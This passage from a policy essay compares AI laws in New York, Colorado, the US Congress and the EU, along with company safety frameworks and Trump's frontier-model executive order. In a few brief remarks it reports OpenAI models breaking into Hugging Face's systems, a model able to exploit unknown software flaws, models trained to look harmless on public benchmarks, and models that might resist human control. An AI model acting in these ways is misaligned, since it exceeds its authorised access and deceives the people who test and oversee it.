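| Supervision | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signature | January 2027 |

Hochul's stated reason was that New York and California should share one benchmark while Congress had not acted. Technology companies had also asked for a shared benchmark, since a developer that releases one model nationwide would rather follow one set of rules.

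Consistency with California explains some of the changes much better than others. Companies do face extra work when two states define an incident differently. But a company follows the same procedure whether the fine for ignoring it is $1 million or $10 million, so consistency did not require the lower penalty. It also did not require New York to drop the ban on unreasonably risky releases, because a company could obey that ban without breaking any rule in California. The lower penalty made the law cheaper to violate, and dropping the ban removed the law's only limit on what a developer may release.

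The sponsors also won something. They kept the 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days in most cases, and they described the result as the strongest AI safety law in the country. The new office, which was not in the bill the legislature first passed, can write rules and publish reports, and it gives the state a permanent staff to watch these companies. If the state funds it well, the office could matter more than the higher fines, which a court might never have imposed.

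### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI Act, as Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers and organisations using these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The organisations using them also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year. These duties were due to begin in February 2026.

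Polis signed the bill but published his doubts about it. He worried that its complicated requirements would hold back new companies and add to a patchwork of state rules, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. For two years after he signed it, technology companies, local employers, hospitals, consumer groups and unions continued to argue over what the law should require.

In a special session in August 2025, negotiators nearly reached a deal to simplify the law, but it fell apart over how developers and the organisations that use their systems should share liability. Each side could accept the duty as long as the other bore most of the risk. Legislators could then agree only to postpone the start to the end of June 2026, because a delay did not require anyone to give up a position.

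In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. The new version, which Polis also signed, starts in January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly assessments. People must still be told when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them, and those who receive an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. A working group that Polis had convened, with members from business and consumer organisations, had proposed the main elements. Businesses had said the old duties were costly and too vague to follow.

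Consumer groups kept the rights that individuals can use, which are valuable to someone whom a lender has rejected because of a wrong address. They lost the yearly assessment, which is harder to replace. It required organisations to look at all applicants together, which is the only way to find out that a system rejects, for example, women twice as often as men. A rejected applicant can't see this from their own notice and explanation. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a person has to suspect discrimination before using it.

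### A federal bill that became stronger

Bargaining doesn't always weaken a bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of what became the FRONTIER Act, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It required the largest developers to publish governance frameworks, report critical incidents and submit to licensed auditors. It also froze state laws on the development of AI models for three years. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports a law firm's view that the freeze was a compromise between federal uniformity and state authority, since earlier proposals would have overridden far more state law for longer.

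Unions and consumer advocates opposed the compromise, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call reported that one safety group complained the compromise did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July the sponsors took out the part on frontier models and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). This unbundled it from the June draft's provisions on fraud, education, research and layoffs, each of which had brought in more people who had to agree. The shorter bill still aimed to set uniform national standards, which the sponsors said would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for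 advanced AI* (2026). Its duties were lighter for smaller developers.

Events then changed what legislators were willing to ask for. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing models, according to an August report, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to adopt binding standards and let states go further.

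By December Trahan had revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a version that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. It would no longer override stronger state laws. Of the three serious frontier AI bills then before Congress, it was still the least prescriptive, and it set no binding federal safety standards. The other two were also new. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

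The timing suggests that the summer's incidents and the campaign against preemption both had an effect, but not how much each contributed. In the formula's terms, they raised the chance that legislators would accept a strict clause, so the sponsor had to concede less to win each agreement. A competing bill with a full licensing system may also have helped by making Trahan's look moderate.

However, the revised bill still has to win the votes it needs. Preemption was the main thing earlier versions offered to companies and to members of Congress who dislike state regulation, so removing it gives them less reason to support the bill. Even getting a vote is difficult. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act needs a majority in the House, probably sixty votes in the Senate, and the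 president's signature, and at each of these points someone can ask to restore the preemption clause.

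## Rules whose details are written by standards bodies and companies

Anyone can follow the bargaining in California, New York and Colorado by comparing successive drafts. That isn't possible for much of AI law, because legislators write a general duty and let someone else work out what it requires. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the training data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative". Suppose a company trains hiring software on 50,000 past applications, of which 300 came from people over sixty. The Act sets no number for judging whether 300 is enough and leaves that decision to a committee of technical experts.

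Legislators have good reasons to delegate. Few could defend a particular number, the right one differs between hiring software and medical scanners, and better methods may appear next year. The EU has written product law this way since 1985, limiting legislation to "essential requirements" and leaving the details to technical standards. But some of those details are also political choices. If the committee accepts 300 instead of 3,000, older applicants get weaker protection without any legislator having voted on it.

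### Standards for high-risk systems

The standards for the AI Act come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, according to Euronews (2025). In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The national bodies appoint its experts, who write drafts in working groups. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment, and normally to a formal vote.

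The European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests the standards and checks the finished texts against the Act. If it approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance applies from then on. Seven Commission officials attend the experts' drafting as observers. They can explain the Act and point out problems, but they have no vote and write none of the text.

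The Commission's check has some force. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also refused to accept the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as proof that a company had the quality management system the Act requires. The two texts use different concepts of risk. Roughly, the standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

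Outsiders have trouble finding out who writes the drafts. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who the expert works for. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the committee. Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) that 54 of its 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. The Commission, however, cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

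Both could be right. Industry has 78 of the 143 members if the consultants count as industry, but companies have only 54, or 38 per cent, if the consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Nobody can choose between these figures without knowing who the consultants' clients are, and the Commission does not even hold the experts' affiliations.

Head counts are a poor guide to influence, since a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The consumer organisation, ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Even so, most experts in an Ada Lovelace Institute study saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, such as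 the time required and the opaque process. The Commission responds that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be public. EU courts had already held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission replied that this applies only once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the courts had not ruled on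 minutes or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case in November without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Such secrecy makes capture very hard to prove or rule out, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that an industry pushed for a change, and a finished standard contains no record of who proposed each clause.

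### What late standards do to the law

The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames both the scale of the work and disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and rules on participation. He thinks the disputes reflected a tension between working quickly and reaching broad agreement on sound standards.

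In October 2025 the two organisations decided to develop the standards faster. Under the plan in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups could still make final comments. If the public enquiry on a standard went well, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. For example, if a trade union spotted a gap in a draft on hiring software but the national bodies approved the draft, companies could rely on the standard with that gap until the committee finished a second edition.

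The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the reference in the Official Journal on 19 October. The other standards the Commission had requested were still in development.

Once a duty applies, a company has to meet it even if no standard exists, but it then has to work out how, and a regulator may disagree with its answer. For biometric systems such as face recognition, a missing standard can make the Act stricter, because a provider with no standard to apply must bring in an outside body, while one that applies harmonised standards may assess its own system. For the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, providers generally assess themselves whether or not a standard exists.

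The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a substitute, with the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The EU postponed the high-risk duties instead.

Even a standard finished on time may leave the hardest decision to the company. Legislators left the standards committee to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the committee's draft standard on risk management passes that decision to companies. The draft was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN. DIN says the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies selling similar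 hiring software could therefore both follow this part of the standard even if one tolerated a wrongful rejection rate of 2 per cent and the other 10 per cent.

This may be the right choice for a standard that has to cover everything from exam marking to border control, since no single error rate would suit them all. But following the standard will therefore prove only that a company has managed its risks methodically, and many people will assume more than that when they hear that a product complies with the AI Act.

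### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts wrote between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Almost a thousand organisations and individuals took part. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk". Its central requirements changed as follows:

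| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; large-scale discrimination | Enough independent expert testing before release |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Independent assessment of systemic risks before release, with an exception for models that count as sufficiently safe |
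| Final text, July 2025 | The same four, plus any other systemic risks the provider identifies for its model | Independent testing of the model, with two exceptions |

Discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. There is a reasonable argument for removing it, because discrimination usually arises when someone uses a model to make decisions about people, which the Act's high-risk rules cover. That argument weakened when the EU postponed those rules. The final text requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, which is firmer than the March draft, where considering them was optional. But a provider that looks and finds nothing has met the requirement. Automated AI research is also no longer listed separately, and is now one of the abilities that providers take into account when they look for risks.

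In the March draft, outside evaluation covered the whole assessment of systemic risk, including whether the company's safeguards were adequate. In the final text, it covers only tests of the model. A provider can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a great deal for biological weapons, where few people have both the expertise and the security clearance. Still, the code requires more than SB 53, which does not require outside evaluation.

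Model providers had better access to the drafting than most participants. They attended their own workshops with the experts who chaired the process, while civil society groups mostly took part through written comments and large online meetings. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected in April 2025. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since the providers would have to carry out the measures. The campaigners' evidence shows that access was unequal, but not which of the changes in the table the companies obtained, and several companies still disliked the result.

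By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must show by other means that it does. Signing doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. The Commission could give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. In February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission, among other things, for its reasoning on whether to do so.

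The code's meaning is still developing, again without a vote. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, covers the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code names four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The analysis interprets these roles using the code's purpose and practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns them into a checklist. Such interpretation can strengthen a vague text as easily as weaken it.

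Since the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, it has mostly requested information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further request about their recent safety incidents. The request covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. Three advocacy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

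### When a company writes its own rule

SB 53 delegates more than the EU does because each large developer writes the framework it must follow. The law lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and protects the model from theft, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that can help a novice with more than three of the ten steps in making a dangerous virus, and tests show that its new model helps with five. The developer could hold the model back, or release it in breach of the framework and risk a penalty of up to $1 million. It could also raise the limit to six, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. This last option is legal as long as the developer's public statements are true. The Attorney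 General can enforce the limit in the framework, but has no power under SB 53 to decide that six is too many.

The duty also discourages precise promises, because a developer can be caught breaking a limit of three steps but almost never caught failing to "weigh all the relevant evidence." A company might also put its modest promises in the document it publishes to comply with the law and its ambitious ones elsewhere.

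Anthropic's experience illustrates both problems. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law and continued to describe the scaling policy as voluntary. SB 53 therefore probably did not bar Anthropic from removing its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, though no court has tested this.

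Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Tests were also less decisive than the company had hoped, and often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company probably couldn't implement some of the old policy's strictest security measures without government help, and governments had done little. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals. It also keeps a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

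These reasons are serious, but most were foreseeable in 2023. Competitors were always likely to continue, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who had seen an early version of the new policy, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The narrower promise is also hard for outsiders to apply, because Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met.

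Some safety advocates concluded more broadly that years of work on company policies had taken talent and attention away from laws that would slow AI directly, such as strict liability for harm. Defenders replied that political support for slowing AI had been much weaker than they had hoped, and that laws requiring a pause had made no progress. Company policies, by contrast, had made testing for dangerous abilities normal and had supplied much of the content of SB 53 and the EU code. Both sides can cite this influence as evidence, because a law built from company policies also shares their weak point.

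Other revisions have loosened some company rules and extended others. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. A month earlier, OpenAI had added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind broadened its framework by adding harmful manipulation and saying more about models that might resist human control.

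If several companies have a clause like OpenAI's, one careless release can loosen the rules for all of them. They would all still be complying with SB 53, which requires each company to follow its own framework.

The EU code makes it harder for companies to rewrite their frameworks. A signatory must send its framework and any updates to the AI Office, and the framework must include prescribed elements such as defined risk levels and safety margins. The AI Office can therefore object that a framework is inadequate even if the company follows it. But signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Office needs enough expertise to argue that a criterion is too lax.

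### Symbolic compliance

Officials may come to treat the documents themselves as proof of safety. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happened in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. To show that they were complying, employers created written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Some of these measures changed how employers treated people, but others were symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms a law seems to require without changing its conduct.

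Judges first mentioned these structures in passing, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually, in some cases, inferred that an employer was fair because it had them. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this kind of deference had grown. Such deference is sometimes justified. A grievance procedure that regularly overturns managers' decisions is good evidence of fairness, but a judge has to check that the procedure actually does so.

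AI governance has followed a similar path much faster. Companies devised safety frameworks in 2023, and by 2025 California law required them. In Edelman's account, employers shaped the courts' idea of compliance over decades, whereas California's legislators adopted the companies' form of compliance from the start. EU law also defers to outside standards by presuming that companies that follow them comply, but only after the Commission has checked the standard. EU officials showed that they can refuse a standard industry already uses when they rejected ISO/IEC 42001.

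*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) provides some evidence of symbolic practices inside AI companies, though the evidence predates these laws. The study is based on interviews with 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies within the previous three years. They had often set up release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but these frequently failed to change the products because the ethics staff had no authority over the products and depended on support from senior managers. Interviewees had more success when they could present a change as preparation for regulation or an improvement in product quality. Concerns that fitted neither description got much less attention.

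The study relied on what staff reported, and people who lack authority may underestimate their influence. It also contains a point in favour of formal duties, because if the prospect of regulation is an ethics team's best argument, even a law that mainly requires documents can help that team, as long as product managers believe somebody will read them.

### What delegation is good for

Delegated rules vary a lot in how quickly they are written, although delegation is often defended as faster than legislation. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request, longer than the Act itself, which took a little over three years from proposal to publication. The code of practice took less than a year, and a company can rewrite its own framework in a few weeks. Much of the difference comes from how many people have to agree, so faster processes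 also tend to have fewer people who can object to a weak clause.

Expertise is a better argument for delegating these details, because legislators would probably make worse choices than engineers about how to measure a model's error rate or secure a data centre. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* accepts that the present European system works well for making products compatible and for minimum health and safety protection. It calls for the Commission to preside over the drafting of some standards for digital services, where powerful companies have more room to exploit the process.

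Their distinction is useful for AI, although a single standard can fall on both sides of it. An engineer can work out how to test whether hiring software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. But how large a difference the law should tolerate is a question about fairness, which engineers have no special claim to answer.

Nobody knows today what the best test for loss of control will be in 2028, so a test written into statute now would almost certainly be the wrong one. A company that can change its tests without waiting for a legislature can replace an obsolete one and make its models safer, but it can also replace a test that its next model is about to fail.

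## Pressure to protect growth and the technological lead

Officials may weaken an AI rule because they fear for the economy, even if no company has asked them to. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained this fear in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, whom to hire and where to build. A government can forbid a firm to pollute a river, but it can't order one to open a factory, so it has to give firms reasons to invest. Voters tend to blame governments for unemployment and slow growth, so officials who want to stay in office consider what business needs even before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business.

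In a 1982 article, Charles Lindblom compared the market to a prison because it punishes reforms automatically. Suppose a state requires an expensive test of AI models, and a developer builds its $10 billion data centre in the state next door. Even if the developer was only comparing costs and didn't mean to influence anyone, the first state loses the construction jobs, and other governors notice.

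Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because their test requires an industry to push deliberately for a change. It is also harder to document than lobbying, because a register of meetings would not show that an official dropped a clause out of worry.

Lindblom's theory doesn't easily explain cases in which business loses. Around 1970, the US Congress passed strict laws on air pollution and workplace safety that many companies opposed. The political scientist David Vogel argued that business has less political influence when people take prosperity for granted, and more when they worry about the economy. Its influence also depends on whether firms can leave. A developer can move a data centre fairly easily, but it would be reluctant to give up 450 million potential customers in the EU.

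By Vogel's reasoning, AI companies are in a strong position in the United States because so much recent growth has come from building the technology. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent. The 92 per cent figure overstates how much the country depended on AI, because it covers all software and computers and because many of the chips were imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate output. Furman also noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have helped other industries. But a president who sees such a number will be reluctant to slow AI investment in the hope that other industries would make up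 the growth.

### The race with China

American officials often frame concerns about growth as concerns about competition with China. They argue that if a US developer has to wait for a government review, Chinese developers will use the time to catch up and win customers abroad. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm RANE, warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow US innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

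How far a review sets a developer back in such a race depends on what the developer does while it waits. If its engineers keep working on the next model, a 90-day review makes every model 90 days late, but after ten models customers are still only 90 days behind, rather than 900. The delays would build up if the developer needed the income from one model to train the next, if it learned a lot from watching customers use each model, or if the reviewers had a queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, and doubt that the government's testing centre has the staff to keep up.

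The argument also rests on the false assumption that Chinese developers face nothing similar. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before they launch, though this mostly covers what a chatbot might say and so may take less time than a search for hacking abilities.

### Executive Order 14409, from draft to signature

Trump's order on frontier models began with a security scare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, floated licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.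 An attack on the banks would also hurt growth, so concern for the economy could be a reason for regulation as well as against it.

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

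David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, had called Trump beforehand. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he passed on industry concerns that a voluntary review could become mandatory licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* also mentions calls from other technology leaders. Other accounts give less weight to lobbying. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", and Politico reported that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

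The cancelled order would have set up a voluntary scheme, though some coverage suggests that Trump had rejected a compulsory one. The leaked draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, calls for agencies to design a "voluntary framework" and contains the signed order's clause against mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the cancelled version as having "stricter requirements", and reports that Sacks secured a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one. Those others may have made their case at some point in the negotiations, but they had already lost by 21 May.

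Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that to require licensing, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or ask Congress for a new one. The order's use of the word "voluntary" therefore partly reflects the limits of the president's legal authority.

Trump signed the order on 2 June, with the review window cut from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had complained that the longer window would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. CSIS calls the 30-day window a likely compromise between officials worried about security and officials sympathetic to the industry. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's lawyer, considered the change only a minor win for technology companies, because the order kept everything else they disliked.

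This episode involved both lobbying and the fear Lindblom described, and it is difficult to separate them. Sacks clearly tried to change the policy, and it moved in the direction he wanted. But Axios reports that Trump was not keen on the order to begin with. A president who already believed that regulation threatens growth would have needed little persuading, and might have cancelled the ceremony after reading the draft even if Sacks had not intervened.

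Whether the public lost much also depends on how long a proper test takes. If government testers can find a model's worst hacking abilities in three weeks, 30 days is enough and the other 60 would only have delayed a useful product, but if they need two months, they will have to stop halfway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order could fail if the review is too short to identify the risks, if developers decline to take part, or if the criteria cover too few models. It also notes that the order came with no new money.

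### A voluntary review that worked like a licence

Within weeks the government was controlling releases more tightly than either version of the order had proposed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public use. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news", and the company did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

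The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded on the day of OpenAI's announcement that the order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements, so developers could not tell what they had to change to make officials comfortable with a release.

A White House official confirmed, without describing its contents, that the agencies had finished their framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House on 4 August to review it. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that the framework covered only closed models, which customers can use but not download, and that officials told the companies they would not yet ask for tests of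 open models. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been final.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. This gives the largest companies an advantage even if no one lobbied for it. A developer who knows how the government will test a model can prepare, while a newcomer has to guess. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking benchmark would help developers train models to look harmless on it. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but the government could still publish the rules on who must take the test and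 what happens afterwards.

On 13 October, while the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner had made the case in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials decide which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI formally agreed to the officials' request, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. According to 高, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly thought that a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

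"Licensing" is arguably the wrong word, because two interventions in one month do not make a system and the government has not announced that every new model needs approval. The export controls also came from a separate legal power that existed before the order. But a company deciding whether to cooperate will care more about what happened to Anthropic than about which law the government used.

The result is distortion, not simply dilution. The order scored zero on the yardstick for effective strength because it has no penalty of its own. The threat of export controls supplies one from outside, so the real score is above zero, but nobody outside the process can estimate it because the requirement is secret. Companies that opposed a written rule for fear of licensing ended up with something close to licensing and no written rule to appeal to. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that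 cancelling the order would leave government access dependent on back channels and case-by-case terms, and the signed version did not prevent that.

The order could also strengthen later policy. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a compulsory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the order directs agencies to develop that measure.

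The administration publicly preferred promises to legislation. At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the kind of treatment Anthropic received in June.

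Concern for growth could also have led Trump's advisers to support regulation. CSIS notes that the high valuations of AI companies depend on mass adoption, which public distrust could prevent, and that Americans overwhelmingly want federal regulation even if it slows innovation somewhat. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that large firms may hesitate to use new models if they can't tell how risky the models are. Regulation's benefits for adoption take longer to appear than a delayed product launch and are harder to credit to a particular rule, so an official worried about next quarter's growth figures will probably give them too little weight.

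### The EU's Digital Omnibus

European governments worry that Europe never gained a lead in AI. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote an influential report for the European Commission that blamed some of Europe's weakness in technology on burdensome regulation. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed pausing only the high-risk rules.

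The Commission's practical reasons were that the technical standards were late and many countries had not named the authorities that would supervise companies. It also wanted to make the Act simpler and cheaper to follow, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists among the amendment's aims. The missing standards are a good argument for a later start, since companies would otherwise have to prepare for requirements that nobody had spelled out. But they don't explain why the Commission also wanted to shorten a public register or relax the duty to train staff, changes that make sense only as a way to reduce costs.

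The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, changed the proposal considerably:

| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final amendment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
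| Start of duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Twelve months after that confirmation, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in high-risk areas that providers judge not to be high-risk | No public registration | Public registration, with less information |
| AI literacy of staff | Governments encourage companies to improve it | Companies must take measures to support it |
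| AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | No new ban | Ban, from December 2026 |

The original dates were August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for products, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. Under the Commission's version, the duties could have started earlier if the standards had been ready, but anyone on a standards committee who preferred a later start would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, though legislators could still postpone the duties again if the standards are incomplete in 2027.

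The public register survived because legislators restored it. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the Commission wanted to exempt providers from registering if they had assessed their own systems as not high-risk. These companies have the most to gain from a generous assessment. If a provider decides that its software for ranking job applicants performs only a minor preparatory task, a regulator or a trade union might never learn that the software exists without at least a short entry in the register. New York City's inspectors could not overcome the same problem.

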